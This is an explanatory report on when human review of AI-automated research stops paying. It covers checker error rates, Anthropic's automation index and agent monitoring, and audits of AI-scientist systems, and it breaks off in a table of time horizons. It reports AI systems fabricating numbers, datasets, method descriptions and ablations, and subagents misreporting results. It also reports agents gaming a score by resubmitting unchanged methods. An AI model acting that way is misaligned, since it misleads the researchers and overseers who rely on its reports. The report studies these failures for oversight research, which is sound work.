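# When can humans stop checking AI research? Verification and reliability thresholds for automated research loops

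## What do people still check when AI does the research?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research consists largely of software experiments. A researcher has an idea for improving a model, writes code to try it, trains a model with and without the change, compares the two and decides what to do next. This cycle is called the research loop. By 2026, AI systems could carry out most of it from a short instruction, and their developers were using them to do so.

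In human review, a person examines an AI system's research output before anyone relies on it, and can reject or correct it. Review takes skilled time and delays a research loop that otherwise runs at machine speed. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a June 2026 essay that human code review had become the new bottleneck in its own work. Whether people could review less depends on how often the output is wrong, how much harm a mistake does, and whether a check that needs less human time would catch the mistake.

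### One pass through the loop

Take an AI agent, meaning a model that can run programs and act on the results without a person typing each command. It works for a company that trains language models. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model in many small steps, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. The agent proposes to lower the learning rate more slowly towards the end of training. It edits the training code, trains one small model the old way and one the new way, and gives both a test of 500 maths questions. The old model gets 305 right (61.0%) and the new one 316 (63.2%). The agent writes a page recommending the change for the company's next large model. (The case and its numbers are hypothetical.)

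A reviewer could start by checking whether the research question is worth answering. If the company already uses a better schedule for its large models than the agent's baseline, a gain over that baseline is useless, however accurately the agent measured it.

People also check the code. The edit should change only the learning rate. Suppose it also lets the new model train for 5% more steps, because the learning rate's slower decline takes longer to finish. The extra training might account for the whole gain. A reviewer reading the edit line by line could find this, but could also miss it, since every line looks reasonable on its own.

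The measurement can also be wrong. An evaluation harness, the program that runs each model and scores its answers, might mark "0.5" wrong where the answer key has "1/2", which would penalise models that tend to write decimals. Some of the benchmark's 500 questions might be in a model's training data, in which case its score would partly reflect memory.

Even when the code and the test are sound, people still need to check whether the result supports the claim. The gain here is 11 questions out of 500, or 2.2 percentage points. If each question is treated as an independent draw, each score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500), or about 2.2 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points, which is larger than the gain. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this big, in either direction, nearly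 half the time. This calculation is rough because both models answered the same questions, which probably shrinks the error, while retraining from a different random starting point would add to it. A reviewer would also want to know how many other schedules the agent tried before it reported this one.

Finally, someone decides whether to act on the result. Using the new schedule in a large training run takes a lot of computing time, and a reviewer could believe the result and still refuse because they doubt that findings from small models hold for large ones.

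Mistakes in early steps carry through to later ones. If the new model had 5% more training, the harness will still report 63.2%, and that figure will look normal. A person who reads only the agent's final page can check the statistics and the recommendation, but has almost no chance of finding the fault in the code. So "a human reviewed it" could mean that someone spent a morning reading the code and logs, or two minutes reading a summary.

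### Three jobs for the human in the loop

People use "human in the loop" to mean at least three jobs. One is catching errors, such as noticing the extra training steps. Another is authorising action, such as approving or rejecting the large run. A person can do that without finding any error, because somebody has to answer for the money and the risk. The third is choosing goals, for instance deciding that the company wants better maths rather than a cheaper model.

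People often do two of these jobs with one click. An engineer who approves a code change is both vouching that it is correct and allowing it to take effect. If an agent never made mistakes, nobody would need to catch its errors, but a company might still want a named person to authorise an expensive or dangerous run. People would also still have to decide what goals the company should pursue, however accurate the agent was.

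People can stop checking AI research when they no longer need to catch its errors or authorise action. They could still choose its goals long after that. Anthropic's June essay describes a roughly similar scenario, in which humans keep control of direction while a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on that path. The website The State of AI interprets the same essay as saying that choosing goals is the substantial gap in what Claude can do, and that the human share of the work is directing and reviewing.

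### Checkers and their mistakes

A checker is a person or program that accepts or rejects an output. It can be the reviewer in the example, a test suite (small programs that run the code and compare the results with known answers), a proof checker (a program that verifies each step of a formal mathematical proof) or a second AI model. Every check has four possible outcomes. The counts below assume that an agent hands in 100 reports, of which 20 are wrong.

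| | Report is correct (80) | Report is wrong (20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checker accepts | Correct acceptance: 72 | Miss: 5 |
| Checker rejects | False rejection: 8 | Caught error: 15 |

The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. A false rejection is a correct output that the checker rejects. This checker rejects 8 of the 80 correct reports, or 10%.

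Of the 77 reports the company accepts, 5 are wrong, so an accepted report has about a 6.5% chance of being wrong. Neither of the earlier figures gives this chance, which is what someone about to use a report cares about most. It depends on the agent as well as the checker, because a worse agent with the same checker would leave more wrong reports among those accepted.

A checker that accepts everything makes no false rejections but misses every error, while one that rejects everything misses no errors but lets no research through. A claim that a checker "catches 95% of errors" therefore means little unless we also know how much good work it rejects. False rejections are easy to overlook because a company that discards a good idea may never learn that it was good. Misses are hard to count because a checker doesn't know which errors it missed. Measuring a miss rate requires outputs with known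 errors, such as ones planted for the test.

### When checking is easier than producing

Review is worthwhile partly because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a lot of trial and error by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Some research results are similarly easy to check. A reviewer can test an agent's claim that it made a program faster by timing the program, and its claim that it found a bug by running an input the agent supplies to trigger it.

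Other outputs have no such shortcut. A single copied question would refute the claim that none of the 500 test questions occurs in the training data, but confirming the claim means searching all the data, including for reworded questions. Claims that something is absent are often harder to confirm than to refute, and research depends on many of them, such as that the edit changed nothing else or that no simpler explanation fits.

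Checking a result sometimes takes more work than producing it, because the original evidence was thin. In the running example, the agent trained two models and compared them on one test of 500 questions. A reviewer would need about 3,900 questions to bring the standard error of the difference down to 1.1 points, half the reported gain. The reviewer would also want to train several more pairs of models to see whether the gain recurs.

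Reviewing code takes time too, because the reviewer has to work out why the author included each line. A long, unfamiliar piece of code can take longer to understand than a skilled person would need to write a short version. There may be no test at all for the choice of question at the start of the loop, since people can still disagree about whether an experiment was worth running long after the results are in.

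### A scale for how much the person does

*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, proposes a way to describe this division of labour. It is modelled on O*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy and the tasks in each. Economists use O*NET to track automation, but its entries for computer research are too broad to help much here. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore broke AI research and development (R&D) into six categories and more than sixty tasks, some as specific as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. They rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they thought current AI automates it.

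| Level | What the AI does | What remains for the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, not used | Adds nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | Everything, done much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives the work and "reviews everything" |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
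| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and "approves outputs" |
| 5, autonomous | Works end to end | "Little or no human involvement" |

Most of the difference between the top two levels, 4 and 5, is human review. The agent with the learning-rate idea works at about level 4 if someone reads its page and decides whether to use the new schedule in the large run. At level 5, the schedule could go into that run without anyone's approval.

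The scale doesn't specify how much review "approves outputs" requires. The wording of level 4 would fit both an engineer who reruns the experiment before approving it and one who approves everything unread, though in the second case the work is effectively autonomous. The levels also don't measure correctness. A company could move a task to level 5 because the AI had become reliable, or because reviewers couldn't keep up and the company stopped asking for their approval.

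Denain, Kwon and Ho call the ratings quite subjective and suggest that internal benchmarks might do better. They also point out that future AI systems might make progress in ways unlike today's human research, and a list of human tasks would miss that progress.

### How far Anthropic says it has got

Three months later Anthropic applied the scale to itself. In September 2026 it published Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced a prototype "R&D Automation Index". Claude worked at level 4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work measured had reached level 5. (The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* gives the starting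 point as 1% in March, which fits the same curve.)

By subtraction, more than 64% of Anthropic's research work in August was at level 3, where a person still makes the decisions and assembles the result. People were therefore doing much more than approving finished outputs for most of that work.

Anthropic's version of level 5 also seems a little stricter than Epoch AI's. As Mint describes it, the AI would identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Epoch AI's wording allows "little" involvement. A task on which a person spends one minute giving final permission could therefore count as level 5 under Epoch AI's description but level 4 under Anthropic's.

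Anthropic did the rating and says it used its own models to make the judgements. The evidence came from internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. The rating model is itself a kind of checker, and its errors could make the ratings too high or too low.

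The choice of records also affects the percentage. Chat records contain requests to Claude and its replies, but a researcher who spends an hour reading a result and finds nothing wrong may leave one word, or none. These records are therefore likely to be weakest on how much the person did, which is the difference between the upper levels. Weighting affects the percentage too, since the same ratings can give different totals depending on whether each task counts once or is weighted by the hours staff spend on it.

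The rise in level 4 work is much more certain than the exact figure for August, which could be 15% or 35% rather than 26%. A rater that habitually mistook level 3 for level 4 should have made the same mistake with February's work, but it rated almost none of that work level 4. Unless the kind of records changed in those six months, the division of labour probably did shift in some way.

In the same post, Anthropic published figures showing that people are already absent from most of the monitoring of its agents' actions. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened every action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate system examined transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for further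 automated review, of which about 50 went to a human. Business Today reports that one to two transcripts per 1,000 were flagged, so a person saw roughly one in every one to two million through this process.

These monitors look for threats and for troubling behaviour that builds up across agents, which is a different task from finding a flawed comparison in an experiment. Staff who supervise the agents' research see far more of it than 50 transcripts a week. Still, Anthropic has largely handed authorisation of individual actions to a program. The block rate of one in 47,000 does not show how well that program works, because it could result from a low miss rate and very few bad actions, or from a high miss rate and many bad actions.

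An outside assessment by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, followed in November. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as writing that staff told it the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance, not fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

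That agrees with an index that shows nothing at level 5, but the confirmation is only partly independent, because METR was relaying what Anthropic's staff had told it and outsiders cannot examine much of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

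Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi also quotes, extrapolated the index to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and plausibly to nearly full automation by the end of that year. The mid-2027 date extends an existing trend in the index. Nearly full automation would require large amounts of work to reach level 5, but every level 5 reading so far is zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to METR that many of its conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he describes METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He defends the redactions but accepts that they make METR's work harder for others to check. He also promises Anthropic's own analysis of the speed of its progress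 within weeks.

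## How often is AI research output wrong, and how hard are the errors to see?

The error rate of AI research output varies with the task. By mid-2026, agents completed most of the coding tasks that researchers at leading companies gave them, but agents that took on a whole research question often wrote papers whose claims did not hold up. The published figures are also hard to compare because they differ in what they count as a failure.

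### Success rates inside the companies

Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* reports how often Claude succeeded in coding sessions with Anthropic staff. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while it would normally take two to three days.

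That result is easy to check because the jobs either crash or they don't. The 76% is harder to interpret. Claude was also the judge, and it counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction, so a mistake that neither the user nor the judge noticed would count as a success. The other 24% isn't an error rate for finished work, since it can include sessions in which an engineer spotted a mistake and Claude fixed it.

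In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the last six months involved at least one human intervention.

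Many of those successes would probably count as failures under Anthropic's rule, which excludes sessions that needed correction, though a person can also intervene to add information or change the goal. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier found uncertain. These probably include much of the work that is hardest to judge, such as an analysis with no test to pass. Neither company's figure measures how often a result that looks finished is wrong.

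### Alignment research with a score to aim for

For some research problems, a program can score each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate program.

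The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants.

Chen and colleagues checked the agents' results in several ways. The agents never saw the test questions. Each of the ten problems also had a hidden benchmark, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also did better in almost every comparison under Petri, an automated audit in which an AI model invents conversations meant to provoke the misbehaviour. One AI monitor read the code for each method before it ran, and another searched the agents' records afterwards for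 cheating and found 39 cases among 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

This is good evidence that AI research can hold up without a person reviewing each result, but people had done much of the checking in advance. They chose the benchmarks and inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each before including it.

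The automatic checks still missed a decline in instruction following. Methods were supposed to preserve the model's general abilities, which were tested partly with IFEval, a set of prompts that measures how well a model follows instructions. IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each fall was within the margin of error, so every method passed the check. But if the methods had no real effect on IFEval scores, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. This estimate treats the ten runs as independent, which isn't quite right because they share the same prompts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged.

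A good score in an experiment can also fail to carry over to real use. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

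### Two open-ended research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no score. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent gets the central question of a good but unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's answer. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

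They used two submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One, which involved researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other, from a team that included Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, is about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for.

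Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension. It also had full web access, computing time for experiments and $3,000 of credits for running the AI model. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and delegate work to other agents. People stepped in to fix a bug in OpenClaw, grant the extension and ask for more readable drafts.

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing their own computing environments. But the original authors, who graded both papers, rejected them. The personas paper scored 2 ("reject") on a scale from 1 to 6, and the tabular-data paper scored 1 ("strong reject"). For quality alone, they scored 2 and 1 out of 4. The graders rated their confidence 4 and 5 out of 5.

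Nguyen, who graded the tabular-data paper, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal from inside the model could work after trying a few without success. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, found the choice of experiments bizarre and thought the agent had chosen them after seeing results.

Kirgis and colleagues went through the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures:

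- **Poor judgement about what a publishable result requires.** The agents tested their ideas on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets and treated the outcome as settled.
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiment.
- **Failure to backtrack.** The agent working on tabular data rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked for could not exist.
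- **Poor awareness of resources.** Both agents spent less than half of their credits, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline.
- **Instruction drift.** The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread.

To find out whether Claude or OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues reran the tabular-data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's program for running agents. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to properly test the one it chose. It also ended with a weak negative result.

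Two papers are far too few to give an error rate. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged the negative result on tabular data.

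There is also some evidence that AI judgement is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A Claude judge preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The comparison favours the models because it includes only moments when the human had chosen badly. It also covers only single steps, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations failed to reconsider a whole project.

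A rejected paper does not necessarily contain false results. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments in their papers. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent corrected each case before the final draft. The agents also supplied code to reproduce every result. A reviewer who only reran that code would probably have found nothing wrong, because the problems were in the choice of data and the agents' conclusions from it.

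### Papers compared with their code and logs

Other AI-written papers contain plain falsehoods. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Beel and colleagues of The AI Scientist, a system built by the company Sakana to write complete papers. Coding errors stopped five of the system's twelve experiments. The other seven led to manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers.

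Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) carried out a larger audit in *ScientistOne*. They had five systems, all using the same underlying model, write 15 papers each on problems in computer systems. They then reran the submitted code, looked up every reference and had an AI model compare each paper's description of its method with the code.

| System | Reported score matched a rerun | Method description matched the code | References that did not exist |
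| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Scientist-v2 (Sakana) | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 159 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 196 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 42 of 201 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 | 21 of 222 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 337 |

Excluding ScientistOne, which Meng and colleagues built themselves, 18 of 48 reported scores did not match when the submitted programs were rerun. In one paper, AI Scientist-v2 reported a score of 25.39, but the program it submitted scored 22.79. The reported score came from a different version that the system had tried in a side experiment. Some other mismatches are less serious. Several AutoResearchClaw programs failed because helper files were missing, which makes their results unreproducible but doesn't prove that the original scores were false.

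The method descriptions were often worse than the scores. In AutoResearchClaw, the agent that wrote the paper could not see how the program worked, so it made up names and descriptions for the algorithm. Even ScientistOne produced one paper that claimed to use a language model to guide its search, when the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. (AI Scientist-v2's low count in this column partly reflects a poor fit between that system and the tasks.)

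ScientistOne's lead deserves some caution because its developers designed the audit. A paper can also pass the audit without being good. An automated reviewer accepted only 6 of ScientistOne's 15 papers and gave them an average soundness score of 2.3 out of 4.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, also audited their own system. Depending on the task and the kind of evidence, between 3.6% and 16.7% of its claims either contradicted the sources, code or experiments behind them or could not be verified. Three rival systems did worse in every comparison, mostly because more of their claims were unverifiable. Since these percentages include unverifiable claims, the rate of outright contradiction is lower, and nobody knows how many of the unverifiable claims are wrong.

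Developers can choose which papers to show, so a complete set gives a fairer picture of a system's work. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept all 166 papers their system wrote in its first public run, along with the code and logs. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. The reviewers found some strong work, but also repeated problems with narrow experiments, weak methods and research integrity.

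Like the extra training steps in the learning-rate example, some of these faults don't show in the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo and colleagues found that both systems they examined occasionally made up datasets, or used only part of the data provided, without mentioning it in the paper. Liu and colleagues report that, on a set of constructed cases, an auditor detected such problems with 53.7% accuracy from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with access to the records of the work. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes the extreme case, where a system invents all of its ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters) and a reviewer who has only the text cannot tell.

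### From crashes to missing baselines

These errors differ in how much a reviewer needs to know or do to notice them. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to notice.

| Error | What a reviewer needs in order to notice it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A crash | Nothing, because the program stops | Five of the twelve experiments that Beel and colleagues studied |
| A wrong number | The log, or a rerun of the code | 25.39 in the paper, 22.79 from the program |
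| A conclusion that does not follow | A close reading and some knowledge of the field | A few signals fail, so no signal can work |
| An underpowered null result presented as a finding | An estimate of what the test could have detected, and perhaps a larger experiment | Ideas rejected after small tests on synthetic data |
| A missing baseline | Knowledge of what the paper should have contained | No comparison with the best published method |

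Suppose an idea works, but the agent's test is underpowered, meaning it is too small to detect the effect reliably. If the test would detect the gain only 30% of the time, then in the other 70% of cases it will give a null result, meaning it finds no effect, and the agent will discard a good idea. The agent's code runs correctly and its numbers are accurate, and a rerun of the same size would probably also come out null.

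Omissions are hard to see because nothing on the page is false. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. Between them the reviewers caught 93 errors, and all seven that they missed were deletions of information. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) found a similar pattern with 18 AI judges and eight planted faults. When a fault left a contradiction in the study's files, 16 to 18 of the judges flagged it, but only one or two did when something was simply missing.

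Both experiments tested AI reviewers, and people may find different errors easy to spot. Waks and Glocker's experiment is also small and not yet peer reviewed. They had told the judges to abstain if they lacked information, so abstaining may have been the right response to a missing item. By contrast, AI reviewers can be very good at catching numerical errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one set-up caught 91.1% of those planted in astrophysics papers by writing and running small programs to check the numbers.

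The order in the table is rough because it depends on what the reviewer knows. Meng and colleagues used an automated reviewer that could search the literature, and missing comparisons with published methods were among the problems it flagged most often. An expert who knows the standard baseline will notice at once if it is missing. An omission specific to one project, such as a failed run left out of the report, is much harder to spot without a record of what the agent had planned.

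Errors near the top of the table do little harm. A crash wastes some computing time, but nobody relies on the result, and the agent can use the error message to look for a fix. In the shadow evaluations, the agents overcame every technical obstacle except the bug in OpenClaw, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand by Kirgis and colleagues had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve. An error that leaves the result looking plausible produces no error message, so people may build further experiments on the result, or use it in a large training run, before anyone notices the mistake.

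For this reason, an agent with a higher success rate can need more review. For example, one agent might crash on 30 of 100 tasks, return a plausible wrong answer on 2 and get 68 right, while another crashes once, returns 10 plausible wrong answers and gets 89 right. The second agent succeeds more often, but about 10% of the answers it returns are wrong (10 of 99), compared with about 3% of the first agent's (2 of 70).

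## How reliable must an AI system be before human review stops paying?

Human review is worthwhile when it prevents losses greater than the cost of the reviewer's time. Let q be the probability that an output is right, L the loss when someone accepts a wrong one, c the cost of reviewing one output, and m the reviewer's miss rate. The probability q covers only outputs that look finished, so it excludes crashes.

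Accepting an output unread has an expected loss of (1 − q)L. Reviewing it costs c, and the reviewer still passes a share m of the errors, so the expected total is c + (1 − q)mL. Review is the cheaper choice when

c < (1 − q)(1 − m)L

The right-hand side multiplies the chance of an error, the chance that the reviewer catches it and the loss avoided. The two sides are equal at the break-even reliability:

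q* = 1 − c / ((1 − m)L)

Suppose a review costs $200, an accepted error wastes $10,000 of computing and staff time, and the reviewer misses 30% of errors. Reviewing a wrong answer then avoids an average loss of $7,000, so break-even reliability is 1 − 200/7,000, or about 97.1%. An agent with 10 wrong answers among 99 finished ones is far below that, and each $200 review of its work avoids about $707 in losses on average. An agent with 2 wrong answers among 70 is exactly at break-even.

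Cheaper review raises the threshold. At $100 a review, an agent has to be right 98.6% of the time before dropping review makes sense. A worse reviewer lowers the threshold. If a $200 review misses 90% of errors, the threshold falls to 80%, which matters if reviewers miss more as errors become rare. If an accepted error costs less than about $286, a $200 review that misses 30% of errors isn't worth buying even when every output is wrong.

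Accepting unread work can also be worse than throwing it away. Bańka and Chudziak give a rule for when to accept it in *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026). If a correct output is worth V and accepting a wrong one loses L, accepting an output makes sense only when the chance that it is right is at least L/(V + L). With V at $5,000 and L at $10,000, that threshold is 67%.

### What false rejections add

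The formula so far assumes that a reviewer never turns down good work. Let a be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects and F the loss from each. Review then has an extra expected cost of qaF, and the break-even becomes

q* = ((1 − m)L − c) / ((1 − m)L + aF)

If the reviewer rejects 10% of correct outputs and each of these rejections costs $1,000 in repeated work, the break-even reliability falls from 97.1% to 95.8%. If each one instead loses a result worth $5,000, the break-even falls to 90.7%.

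Because of false rejections, even free checking stops being worthwhile once an agent is reliable enough. In the $5,000 case, setting c to zero gives a break-even reliability of 93.3%, above which this checker does more harm than good. The same applies to an automated checker with these error rates.

### When review leaves a fixed error rate

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a slightly different threshold. The setting is software that reads invoices and bank statements, with people checking some of the extracted figures. Lonkar assumes that a reviewed figure has a fixed probability r of being wrong. Review then costs c + rL in total, and it pays when

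q < 1 − r − c/L

The table compares the two thresholds for a $200 review. It uses a miss rate m of 30% and sets r at 3%, the share of all outputs that would still be wrong after review if 10% were wrong before it.

| Loss from an accepted error | Break-even with a fixed miss rate (m = 30%) | Break-even with a fixed residual error (r = 3%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| $100,000 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
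| $1,000,000 | 99.97% | 96.98% |

As the stakes rise, the cost of review becomes negligible next to the loss from an error, so only review's effect on the error rate matters. If the reviewer has a fixed miss rate and removes 70% of the remaining errors, review always lowers the error rate, and the threshold for skipping it approaches 100% reliability as the stakes grow. If there is instead a fixed residual error, so that reviewed work is wrong 3% of the time however good the system is, review makes the output worse once the system is right more than 97% of the time, and no increase in the stakes can justify it.

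Substituting r = m(1 − q) into Lonkar's condition gives the original formula, so the disagreement is over whether fewer errors remain after review as the system improves. Fewer should remain if the reviewer can only accept or reject, because approving a correct experiment cannot make it wrong. But a reviewer who retypes a figure or rewrites an analysis can introduce new mistakes, and some of these will remain however good the system gets. Reviewers of AI research do some of both, so for high-stakes work a company would need to know how often its reviewers' own edits are wrong. Lonkar's paper is theoretical and reports no measurements of r.

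### Long tasks

Errors accumulate when a result depends on many steps. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and the steps fail independently, the chance that all are right is 0.99^50, or about 60%. For the whole chain to have a 97.1% chance of being right, each step would have to be right about 99.94% of the time. Agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so a step's failure rate should count only mistakes that remain uncorrected at the end.

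Long outputs also weaken the review. Bańka and Chudziak consider a reviewer who has time to check only a few randomly chosen claims and rejects the document if any of them is false. If a document has 40 claims and 2 are false, a reviewer who checks 5 will wrongly accept it about 76% of the time, even if they judge every claim they check correctly.

They tested this on documents assembled from fact-checking datasets. Half the documents were reliable, and the rest each contained two false or unsupported claims. When they increased the length from 10 claims to 80 but still checked only 5, the share of unreliable documents that passed rose from 22% to 88%. A document that passed was reliable 82% of the time at 10 claims but only 53% at 80, barely above the 50% expected without any check. To keep that figure at 80%, the reviewer would have to check 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80. The problem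 was much milder when the number of false claims grew with the document, so it mainly concerns long reports with very few errors, which are the kind a good research agent would produce.

A task's length in human working time can stand in for its number of steps. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of over a hundred software tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the chance of success against human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%. Because horizons are measured in human time, an agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

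Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of these curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that the task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon for any success rate p is

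T(p) = T(50%) × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

This makes the 80% horizon about 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1.5% of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could do 14-minute tasks at 99% reliability. At the 97.1% break-even reliability from the example, it could work without review on tasks of about 40 minutes.

Ord also estimated that if the 50% horizon kept doubling every seven months, as it was then, the 99% horizon would reach a given task length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With a doubling time of four months, the lag would be about two years.

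### The constant-rate model against METR's measurements

METR's 80% horizons can be used to test Ord's model, which predicts them from the 50% horizons. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures come from Ord's paper. The o3 and GPT-5 figures are METR's results as the forum user tdo (2025) recorded them in *tdko's Shortform*. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures are METR's first estimates, from February 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
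| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

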